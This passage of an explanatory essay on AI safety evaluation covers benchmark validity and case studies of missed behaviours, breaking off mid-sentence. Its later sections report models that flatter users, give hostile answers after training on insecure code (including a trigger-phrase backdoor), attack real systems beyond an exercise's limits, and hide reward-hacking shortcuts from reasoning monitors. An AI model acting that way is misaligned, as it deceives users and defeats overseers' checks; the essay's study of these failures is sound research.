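A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always says it is 80 per cent sure scores 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. The second term of the Brier score rewards accuracy and has nothing to do with calibration. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the first term. The algebra shows that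 accuracy affects the Brier score, but Ren and colleagues needed the data to show that accuracy almost determines how models rank.

### Vague targets and missing error bars

Some of the confusion begins when people design a benchmark. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent defined what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, and gave harmlessness as an example. In 61 per cent of cases, the makers described their target as a combination of several things. About half offered evidence that their test measured its target.

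Only 16 per cent of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and another refuses 85. The standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points, so a gap of 5 could easily be chance. The review's percentages are approximate, because two experts who independently judged the same 46 papers had an average agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

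Most of those benchmarks test abilities, but Yu and colleagues found similar problems in the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed. Only 79 had definitions or measures grounded in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Nearly all the makers (198) acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. A disclaimer that results "may vary" isn't enough for a reader to judge whether a 5-point gap is meaningful.

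### When nearly every model passes

Researchers look at how models' scores differ to find out whether a test measures one property or several, but on many tests the scores hardly differ. Stewart and colleagues examined the four datasets behind HELM Safety's harmfulness score. On three of them, the average pass rate across 81 models was between 92 and 94 per cent. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average of 67 per cent, had enough variation between models to analyse.

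Saturation of this kind is common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. They judge this against the highest score that any model has reached, even if it is well below 100 per cent. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

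Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $S$ approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. In the formula for the standard error, SE, Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the usual $n$, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

Using $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ can greatly change the index. For a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 98 per cent and the fifth best scores 95, the index is 0.76 with $\sqrt{n}$ and 0.005 with $n$. Akhtar and colleagues class the first value as high saturation and the second as very low. When they replaced $\sqrt{n}$ with $n$, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. They have good evidence that some benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the count of 29 depends on their definition.

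A test can be valid and still be saturated, with every model scoring near the top. The models may have mastered the task, which for a safety test would be good news. But the scores would look the same if the harmful requests were so blatant that any trained model would refuse them. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

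### Difficult requests and different properties

An uneven pattern of passes and failures does not by itself show that a test measures two things. If every model refuses requests for help with violence more often than requests for help with fraud, the fraud requests may just be harder to recognise as harmful. But if one model does better on violence and another on fraud, by more than chance would explain, a single tendency to refuse does not account for both models, because fraud can't be both harder and easier to recognise.

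Item response theory, the source of the simple formula that some psychologists defended against Michell, gives researchers a systematic way to tell these cases apart. For a safety test, $\theta$ is a model's level of the property in question, such as its tendency to refuse, and $b$ is the difficulty of a request. A fuller version of the formula adds a discrimination $a$ for each request, which describes how sharply the chance of passing rises around that difficulty:

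$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

If a model's level is one unit above a request's difficulty, the model has an 88 per cent chance of passing when $a$ is 2 and a 62 per cent chance when $a$ is 0.5. Nobody observes $\theta$, $a$ or $b$, so a computer searches for the values that best match the whole table of passes and failures.

If two properties affect the answers, each model needs two levels, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

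$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[a_1(\theta_1-b_1)+a_2(\theta_2-b_2)]}}$$

A request that depends only on the first property has an $a_2$ of zero. The formula can describe one model that is good at refusing requests about violence and another that is good at refusing requests about fraud, without either kind of request being harder for all models.

### Predicting missing answers to HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied this to HarmBench. Their table had 81 models and 398 requests, or 32,238 marks in all, and a reply passed only if both of HELM's judging models gave it full marks. They took from Borsboom the condition that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it. Their candidate was "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They tested for it as follows:

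1. Hide a random fifth of the marks.
2. Fit a formula with one dimension, or with several, to the rest.
3. Use the fitted formula to predict the hidden marks.
4. Repeat this with four other random fifths.

If one tendency lies behind all the answers, one dimension should predict the hidden marks about as well as several. The error measure was log-loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the formula gave to what happened. Always predicting 50 per cent gives an error of 0.693, and always predicting HarmBench's overall pass rate of 67 per cent gives about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each error back into a typical value of $q$.

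| Formula | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the true mark |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, basic | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two to ten dimensions, without labels | about 0.28 | about 75.6% |
| Three named dimensions | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven named dimensions | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The best one-dimensional version gives each request a minimum chance of passing, no matter how little a model tends to refuse. The three named dimensions are HarmBench's types of request: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The seven dimensions are the subjects of those requests, such as cybercrime and harassment.

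The figure of 0.470 makes one dimension look worse than it is. A simpler formula, with the same discrimination for every request, got 0.330. The basic formula includes that one as a special case, so its best fit to the visible marks cannot be worse. Judging by the published measures of fit, it matched them less well, so the computer probably failed to find the best values. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.322 and 0.258. This gap is smaller but consistent, since three dimensions did better in all five rounds, whichever random values the computer started from.

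Most of the gain seems to come from the copyrighted text. Models' levels on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but their levels on copyright requests correlated with those two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues explain this convincingly. A model can recite a song's words only if it memorised them during training, so a model that memorised little passes these tests without refusing anything.

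They then removed the copyright requests and compared one dimension with two, which gave errors of 0.293 and 0.278. Two dimensions again did better in every round, but the improvement only raised the probability given to the true mark from about 75 per cent to about 76. HarmBench clearly mixes refusing with failing to remember. It is much less clear whether refusing a direct request and refusing one embedded in a longer context are usefully different properties, and Stewart and colleagues do not claim that this result settles the question.

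### Models from different developers

The second test used the identity of each model's developer, which was not in the table. If only a tendency to refuse matters, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any particular request, even if OpenAI built one and Anthropic the other. People who check school exams use the same idea to look for questions that favour one group of pupils over another equally able group.

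Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency and compared the developers within each band. If six of eight OpenAI models and two of four Anthropic models in a band pass a request, the odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI's models and 1 to 1 for Anthropic's, a ratio of 3. For each request, they combined the ratios across bands. Some of the 398 requests would show a large ratio by chance, so they simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer made no difference. They flagged a request only if its combined ratio was more extreme than every ratio in 95 per cent of those tables.

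They flagged 13 requests. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one flag remained. This is the expected result if the overall score mixes different properties. For example, if OpenAI's models were better at withholding copyrighted text and Anthropic's at everything else, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with equal overall scores would differ on copyright requests. Those requests would seem to favour OpenAI, even though the models differed only in their strengths.

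The evidence is thin because there were only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Splitting the 11 into three bands leaves very small groups, and models from one developer are not independent because they share much of their training. Matching models on a narrower set of requests can also hide a real difference between developers on those requests. In a related comparison, models available only through a company's own service passed 78 per cent of requests on average, compared with 51 per cent for models that anyone can download. The first group refused more overall, but no particular request was flagged as unusual.

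### Evidence from answers that people collected for another purpose

HELM's staff produced these marks to average them. Stewart and colleagues used only the published marks and sent no new requests to any model. They found good evidence that the average does not reflect one property, although nobody had chosen the requests to test that.

This is a clear case against the step in the original argument that treats measuring as only recording a result. The evidence about dimensions depends on which requests each model passes, and a model's average shows only how many. Rearranging each model's passes among the requests could remove the evidence for a second dimension without changing any average. If HELM's staff had published only the averages, nobody outside could have discovered the problem.

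A strict operationalist could give the parts separate names, as with Rayleigh's two gases, but could not say that the average had failed to measure a tendency to refuse. HELM's makers never claimed that HarmBench measures a single tendency. Stewart and colleagues proposed "harmful refusal" as the most likely candidate for such a tendency. Their results count against that interpretation of the score, but they don't make the average itself wrong.

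### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

Tests labelled as measuring the same property can also disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, which left 48. Following Campbell and Fiske, they expected benchmarks in the same group to rank the models similarly and benchmarks in different groups to agree less.

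Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another, but they correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be two names for one ability. The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Many pairs of refusal benchmarks, and many pairs of bias benchmarks, had correlations near zero or negative, so "refusal" and "bias" may each cover several properties.

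Whether two scores agreed often depended more on how the benchmarks scored answers than on their subject. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, gives separate scores for gender and race. These two scores agreed better with each other than the gender score did with another benchmark's gender score. A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests in which an AI model judges free replies. Across the tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Campbell and Fiske had found much the same with hungry and thirsty rats in an activity wheel.

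BBQ is meant to measure bias, but its scores may also reflect how well a model reasons. One of its questions mentions that a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias score that companies publish for a new model, so they may be reporting better reasoning as less bias.

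Refusal and over-refusal looked like the most clearly separate pair of properties. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but a formula with a separate level for each property predicted the answers better than one with a shared level. The improvement was 0.062 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks.

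But two scores that reliably move in opposite directions might also reflect one property, general caution, which raises one score and lowers the other. The formula with a shared level cannot represent this unless someone first reverses one set of scores, as Desai and colleagues did when they compared benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour with tests of ability. The figure of 0.062 may therefore exaggerate how separate refusal and over-refusal are.

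Weak agreement does not necessarily make a benchmark bad. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to check newborns. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. A low total is useful as a sign that the baby may need help, even if the score does not measure one underlying property. A company could defend an overall safety score in the same way, but it would have to justify its choice of parts and weights. HELM's average would be hard to defend this way, since a quarter of HarmBench concerns copyright.

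### The same replies under different scorers

Tests of harmfulness differ in their requests and in how they judge the replies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks whose categories of harm all come from the usage policies of major AI companies, and combined each set of requests with each scoring method, making 25 tests. They ran 13 freely available models on these tests. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers judged the same reply.

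For the requests from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, the results were:

| Scorer | Share of replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer counts only answers that give specific harmful detail. Either could define an unsafe reply, but nearly all models fail under the first, so it is of little use for comparing them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out when they compared rankings.

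Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did, with a typical standard deviation of 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for requests. This was true of only eight of the 13 models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The rankings were steady at the top and bottom, but one model adapted for finance moved by nine places. A buyer choosing between two mid-ranked models could therefore get a different answer depending on the benchmark.

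They also asked whether different benchmarks agree about particular harms. Campbell and Fiske's approach requires rankings for the same harm to correlate more strongly across benchmarks than rankings for different harms do within one benchmark. Fraud met this condition narrowly, with correlations of 0.84 across benchmarks and 0.81 with other harms. Four of the ten categories met it, three of them by less than 0.01. Privacy fell far short, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.69, and political campaigning and hate fell nearly as far short. The scorers disagreed most over borderline replies, such as one that explains how data breaches expose private information without giving instructions.

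The agreement on fraud may partly reflect the choice of models. Three of the 13 were variants that other people had deliberately modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Such models will score as unsafe on almost any test, which raises the correlations between all the tests.

### What these analyses cannot supply

Researchers can find that one dimension is too few without learning what the others are. When Stewart and colleagues had a computer choose the dimensions, it did about equally well with any number from two to ten, and the resulting dimensions had no names. They were also not unique, because researchers can rotate the dimensions they get from a table of answers without changing any prediction. Similarly, a surveyor can describe where a house stands by its distances north and east of a church, or by its distances north-east and south-east, and neither pair of directions is the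 true one.

HarmBench's designers sorted the requests into "direct", "contextual" and "copyright" before anyone fitted a formula. These categories predicted the answers better than the unlabelled dimensions did, with fewer adjustable numbers, which gave Stewart and colleagues a reason to take them seriously. If the designers had not thought of a property, somebody would have had to read the requests and replies and come up with the idea.

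The results also depend on which models people test. Stewart and colleagues' newest models date from November 2025. If later models all refuse nearly everything, their scores will vary too little to support much analysis, and the same HarmBench test might then seem to measure little besides memory for songs. To check whether the choice of models mattered, Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, and their main findings held in both groups. But if developers train most of their models in similar ways, two properties that could vary independently may rise together in every model tested, and the analysis would show them as one dimension.

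The choice of requests also limits what researchers can find, because they can only analyse behaviour that some request gave a model the chance to show. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 safety benchmarks (68 per cent) use isolated exchanges of one request and one reply. On such a test, a model that refuses a dangerous question at first but gives in after ten friendly messages will look the same as a model that never gives in.

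Shortening tests can make this worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the method to a wider set of benchmarks, covering harmful compliance, over-refusal, contextual harm and truthfulness, and also uses it to reduce the number of questions. This saves money, and a well-chosen subset can estimate the known properties almost as well as the full test. But a request that fits the known properties badly may be the first sign of another property, and a tester who keeps only the most informative requests may discard that request. Michell made a similar complaint about psychologists who discard questions that do not fit their models.

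Public benchmarks also leave out whole subjects. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities and tendencies relevant to the European Union's AI Act. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human involvement. Fitting more dimensions to the answers would not show whether a model would do these things, because none of the questions gave it an opportunity.

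## Model behaviours that tests missed or found by accident, 2022 to 2026

Even when a test gives a model a chance to misbehave, testers may miss the misbehaviour because it leaves the score unchanged or raises it.

### Flattery that users approved of

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later the company began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about what its staff had checked before the release:

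| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear | Not part of the process |

OpenAI missed sycophancy in GPT-4o although the behaviour already had a name and the company knew about it. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and Ren and colleagues had included a sycophancy benchmark in their 2024 study. OpenAI later discovered that its tests were flawed because it had taken users' approval as a sign that the model was good for them.

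The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the problem. As part of the update, OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and it judged such trials partly by the same ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, this training makes a model more flattering, and the trial then counts their approval as a success. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the training and the trial were two methods with a shared error. OpenAI also thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

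OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over testers' concerns, even when the numbers look good. That is probably wise, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel a model is slightly off. If they feel this about most updates, including good ones, their doubts were a weak reason to stop this one. OpenAI could find out by recording when testers' doubts prove wrong as well as when they prove right.

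The flattery was not hard to spot once the public had the model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and staff saw that something was wrong after only two days of monitoring use of the update and feedback on it.

### Hostile answers from models trained on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues were studying something else when they made their best-known discovery. They wanted to know whether models can describe habits that they have picked up in training, and one of the habits was writing insecure code. Some of the models trained this way also rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the researchers began asking them about other subjects. They reported the results in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The main experiment had four steps:

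1. Collect 6,000 requests for help with code, each with an answer that contains a security flaw and does not mention it.
2. Train GPT-4o further on these examples.
3. Ask it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
4. Have another AI model score each answer for how well it fits human values and whether it makes sense.

On eight selected questions, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time. The answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a longer list of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. This is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, because the researchers fixed the list in advance and could not pick questions for their striking answers.

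Training on secure code did not make the model hostile. Training on the same insecure code also had practically no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the hostility. It seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples was harming somebody who trusted it.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. Asking beforehand was a sensible precaution, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they would have predicted a result.

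Training a model to write insecure code also led it to give hostile answers in conversation. Tests for security flaws and for hostility already existed, but neither gave any reason to expect this link, which was named "emergent misalignment" afterwards. Measuring how often the model refused harmful requests would have given little warning, because it still refused most of them, unlike a comparison model trained to comply. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. It gave hostile answers when the phrase appeared and almost none otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing.

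Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports instead of code, and got hostile or harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters in its training texts. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more hostile, and weakening it made them less so. On this account, the model learns to act like a bad character, not only to write bad code, which would explain why the asker's reasons for wanting insecure code matter so much.

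Anthropic researchers later found broad misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows up on that work outside a company's regular training, using training tasks with similar loopholes.

### Hacking tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic measures how well its models can hack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret piece of information from a target machine. A tester needs to know only whether the model retrieved it to score the exercise. In some exercises built by an outside partner, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake.

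Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents in which models got into the systems of real organisations. The company found them by reviewing transcripts, the full records of what models wrote and did. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation in their written reasoning.

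In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed each output the model had received from its environment to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent during the incident.

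That comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the matter itself, and 27 per cent of the time it did not. In the other cases, it called the evidence real only about one time in 67, and otherwise attributed it to the simulation.

The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and had the model continue from that point many times. When they added signs that the surroundings were real, the model said they might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, as it did without those signs. If the model had attacked real targets only because it mistook them for part of the exercise, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it more careful. It gave up its original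 route only when the researchers added a line stating that the target was on the public internet.

A reminder to stay within the exercise also worked, but not for long. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time immediately after the reminder, and 40 per cent of the time after it had taken three more turns.

Anthropic's first discovery was therefore a flaw in the test, which was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Its second is best described as an unexpected value, because Anthropic knew about the two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, but had not expected them to be so strong. It had already reported milder forms of both, and an earlier model had fixed prices in a simulated business after generating reasons to do so. None of Anthropic's tests before release had combined conflicting signs of whether the setting was real with an exercise that could not be solved within its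 limits.

The assessment also showed that "attacked a real target" covers several faults. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third model, which Anthropic uses only internally, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. A clearer warning that the target was real might have helped the third model, but Opus 4.7 had already recognised this and needed to check whether it had permission.

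### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Anthropic also tried new monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning and look for sabotage or serious recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake misled them too. Google found that written reasoning can also mislead in a different way.

In training, models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it properly. For example, a model that has to write a program may make the program stop and report success before any tests run. Models often mention such shortcuts in their reasoning, so researchers can count words related to cheating as a rough indicator. The study of non-production training mentioned above tracks such a count, but also measures how often the models actually cheat.

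Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also fell, by accident, on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to cheating in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
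| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone watching only the first measure would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, as signs of them did, it would have taken 126 by the end and mentioned 80. The number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46. The number it mentioned would have fallen only slightly, while the word count fell much faster, so the word count was a poor measure even of how openly the model reported its shortcuts.

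In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them, although that run was small and not part of any model Google released. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

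This measure was flawed in a similar way to OpenAI's. Thumbs-ups may be a reasonable sign of good replies, and mentions of cheating a reasonable sign of cheating, until a developer trains a model to get more thumbs-ups or to mention cheating less. Google could see the flaw because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions, that the penalty on reasoning did not directly affect.

### Material that the scores did not need

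In all four cases, the evidence came from something that the original measurement could have done without.

| Case | Enough for the original measurement | What gave the behaviour away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Test scores and users' ratings | Testers' impressions, then everyday use |
| Insecure code | The code, and what models said about writing it | Free answers to unrelated questions |
| Hacking exercises | Whether the model retrieved the secret | Full transcripts |
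| Google's training run | The words in the reasoning | The solutions |

Anthropic's transcripts, like HELM's marks for individual requests, were useful for more than calculating a score. If the company had kept only a list of passes and failures, nobody could have gone back in July to see how the models had behaved.

But keeping the material does not ensure that anyone will notice a problem or act on it. OpenAI's testers had talked to the model at length and sensed that something was off, and the company released it anyway. Anthropic had the transcripts of its fourth incident, from January 2026, for months before anyone found the incident in them.

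Researchers can also find unexpected behaviour without reading free text with an open mind. Google made its discovery by comparing measures that should have moved together, much as Rayleigh had found argon by comparing two weights. The largest searches involve too much text for people to read. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and its researchers read replies that their automated graders had flagged but could not check every judgement. Using a model saves a lot of work, but the model can be misled by the same reasoning that misled the monitors.

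### Whether such discoveries are luck

These discoveries may have been mostly luck. A configuration mistake exposed Mythos 5, and Betley's team happened to have models trained on insecure code for another project. We also hear only about the behaviours that somebody found, so we can't infer from four famous cases how many others went unnoticed.

Chance certainly matters when people read only a sample. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts, and the three incidents it found came from six of them, or about one in 23,500. If a fraction $p$ of transcripts contain such an incident, the chance that someone who reads $n$ of them at random will see at least one is

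$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A person who read 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and would have needed to read about 70,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A team that reads a few hundred replies can find common behaviours, such as the invented police reports in the first section, but will probably miss rare ones.

A systematic search depends less on chance and can give some idea of how much people missed. The first review had left out some transcripts from models that turned out to have internet access, including the transcript of the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan picked out those with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is reasonable evidence that few incidents of this kind remain in those records. The search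 provides very little evidence about other kinds, because the scan would have missed any misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access.

Luck can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic's internal model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, it usually carried on. A single transcript can show that a behaviour is possible, but researchers need repeated runs to learn how often it happens. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models covertly sabotaging research that they object to. It starts with the clearest transcript, then uses similar cases to estimate how often the behaviour recurs across models. Anthropic took a similar approach after the hacking incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared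 with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

Chance strongly affected when people noticed these behaviours but had much less effect on what they established afterwards. Betley's comparison between two sets of identical code would be good evidence no matter how the team came to try it.

The objection is right that nobody can work out from famous discoveries what share of behaviours people miss. Researchers can find some past misses by running new tests on old models. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. This method finds only the misses that somebody has since thought to test for.

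## Evaluations designed to find what nobody specified, 2022 to 2026

Some evaluators try to rely less on luck by not deciding in advance what to look for. They let people question a model however they like, group records of ordinary use, have another AI model investigate it, or search the model's internal activity. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well such methods work by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

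### Questions from crowdworkers and from models

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to make a model behave badly. The method, called red teaming, leaves the subject to the worker:

1. She talks to the model about anything she likes and tries to draw out a harmful reply.
2. She rates how well she succeeded.
3. The researchers group the conversations afterwards and label the kinds of harm in them.

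Unlike the makers of a benchmark, the researchers could add categories after reading the attempts. These drew out open insults and subtler replies, such as nonviolent but unethical advice. The researchers also noticed that some of the models hardest to attack were simply evasive, which they could not have learned from the workers' ratings alone. But people looking for harm tend to overlook everything else. For example, a worker trying to get instructions for a burglary has little reason to notice that the model flatters her.

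Later that year, Ethan Perez and colleagues had models write the tests. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as expressing a desire for power, and a model writes hundreds of short questions to test for it. The researcher filters out poor questions automatically and has people check a sample of the rest. Perez and colleagues made 154 sets of questions this way and found, unexpectedly, that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. The method takes so little work that researchers can test for many more behaviours than before, but they still have to describe each one first.

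### Grouping real conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to sort conversations between its model Claude and the public without a ready-made list of categories. They point out that benchmarks and red teaming "can only test for issues we think to look for". Clio works like this:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
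2. A computer turns the answers into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar answers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges the thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. An analyst browses the groups and follows up anything odd.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and then banned them. A single conversation could not have revealed the network, because one request for a web page full of keywords is not unusual. Sorting 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49.

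To check the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. Clio put 94 per cent of them under the right heading, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that the sorting works, but the check measures only how well Clio recovers categories that the researchers had already chosen.

The question in step 1 also limits what an analyst can discover. The model in the first section falsely claimed to have reported users to the police. If Clio groups its conversations by the user's task, those claims will be scattered among groups about poison, burglary and fraud. An analyst would probably see them together only if she asked what the model claimed to have done. In 2025 Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic instead asked which values Claude expressed in about 300,000 conversations, and extracted 3,307 values. A few small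 groups, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were the opposite of what Anthropic wanted, and probably came from users who had found ways around the model's training. The researchers could find amorality without listing it in advance, but only because they had chosen to ask about values.

Clio also discards any group that comes from only a few accounts, so that analysts cannot identify anyone. This means that if a model does something strange with only a handful of people, analysts will not see it.

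### AI agents that question a model

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for automated audits, in October 2025. An audit has four steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to try.
2. An auditor model develops it into a long conversation, in which it plays the user and makes up whatever else the situation needs.
3. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other worrying behaviour.
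4. A person reads the transcripts with the highest scores.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and new measures to stop models from noticing they are being tested. In May 2026, the company passed the tool to an independent non-profit organisation (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). A related tool called Bloom generates tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen, so a researcher could find a behaviour with Petri and then use Bloom to count how often it occurs. In March 2026, Anthropic also described a method that searches for categories of request on which a model fails, instead of single requests.

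A model may behave better if it can tell that the situation is invented. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often Petri's transcripts of coding work could pass for real ones. The share rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent when they gave the auditor real code, real tool descriptions and the standing instructions that models receive in actual use. The models cheated about as often as before, which suggests that the less realistic audits had not missed much cheating. But most of the improved transcripts still did not pass for real, so a more convincing audit might give a different result.

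### Searching a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for a behaviour inside a model before it shows up in a reply. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. Ideally each feature corresponds to one subject, such as government regulation. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, searched in this way:

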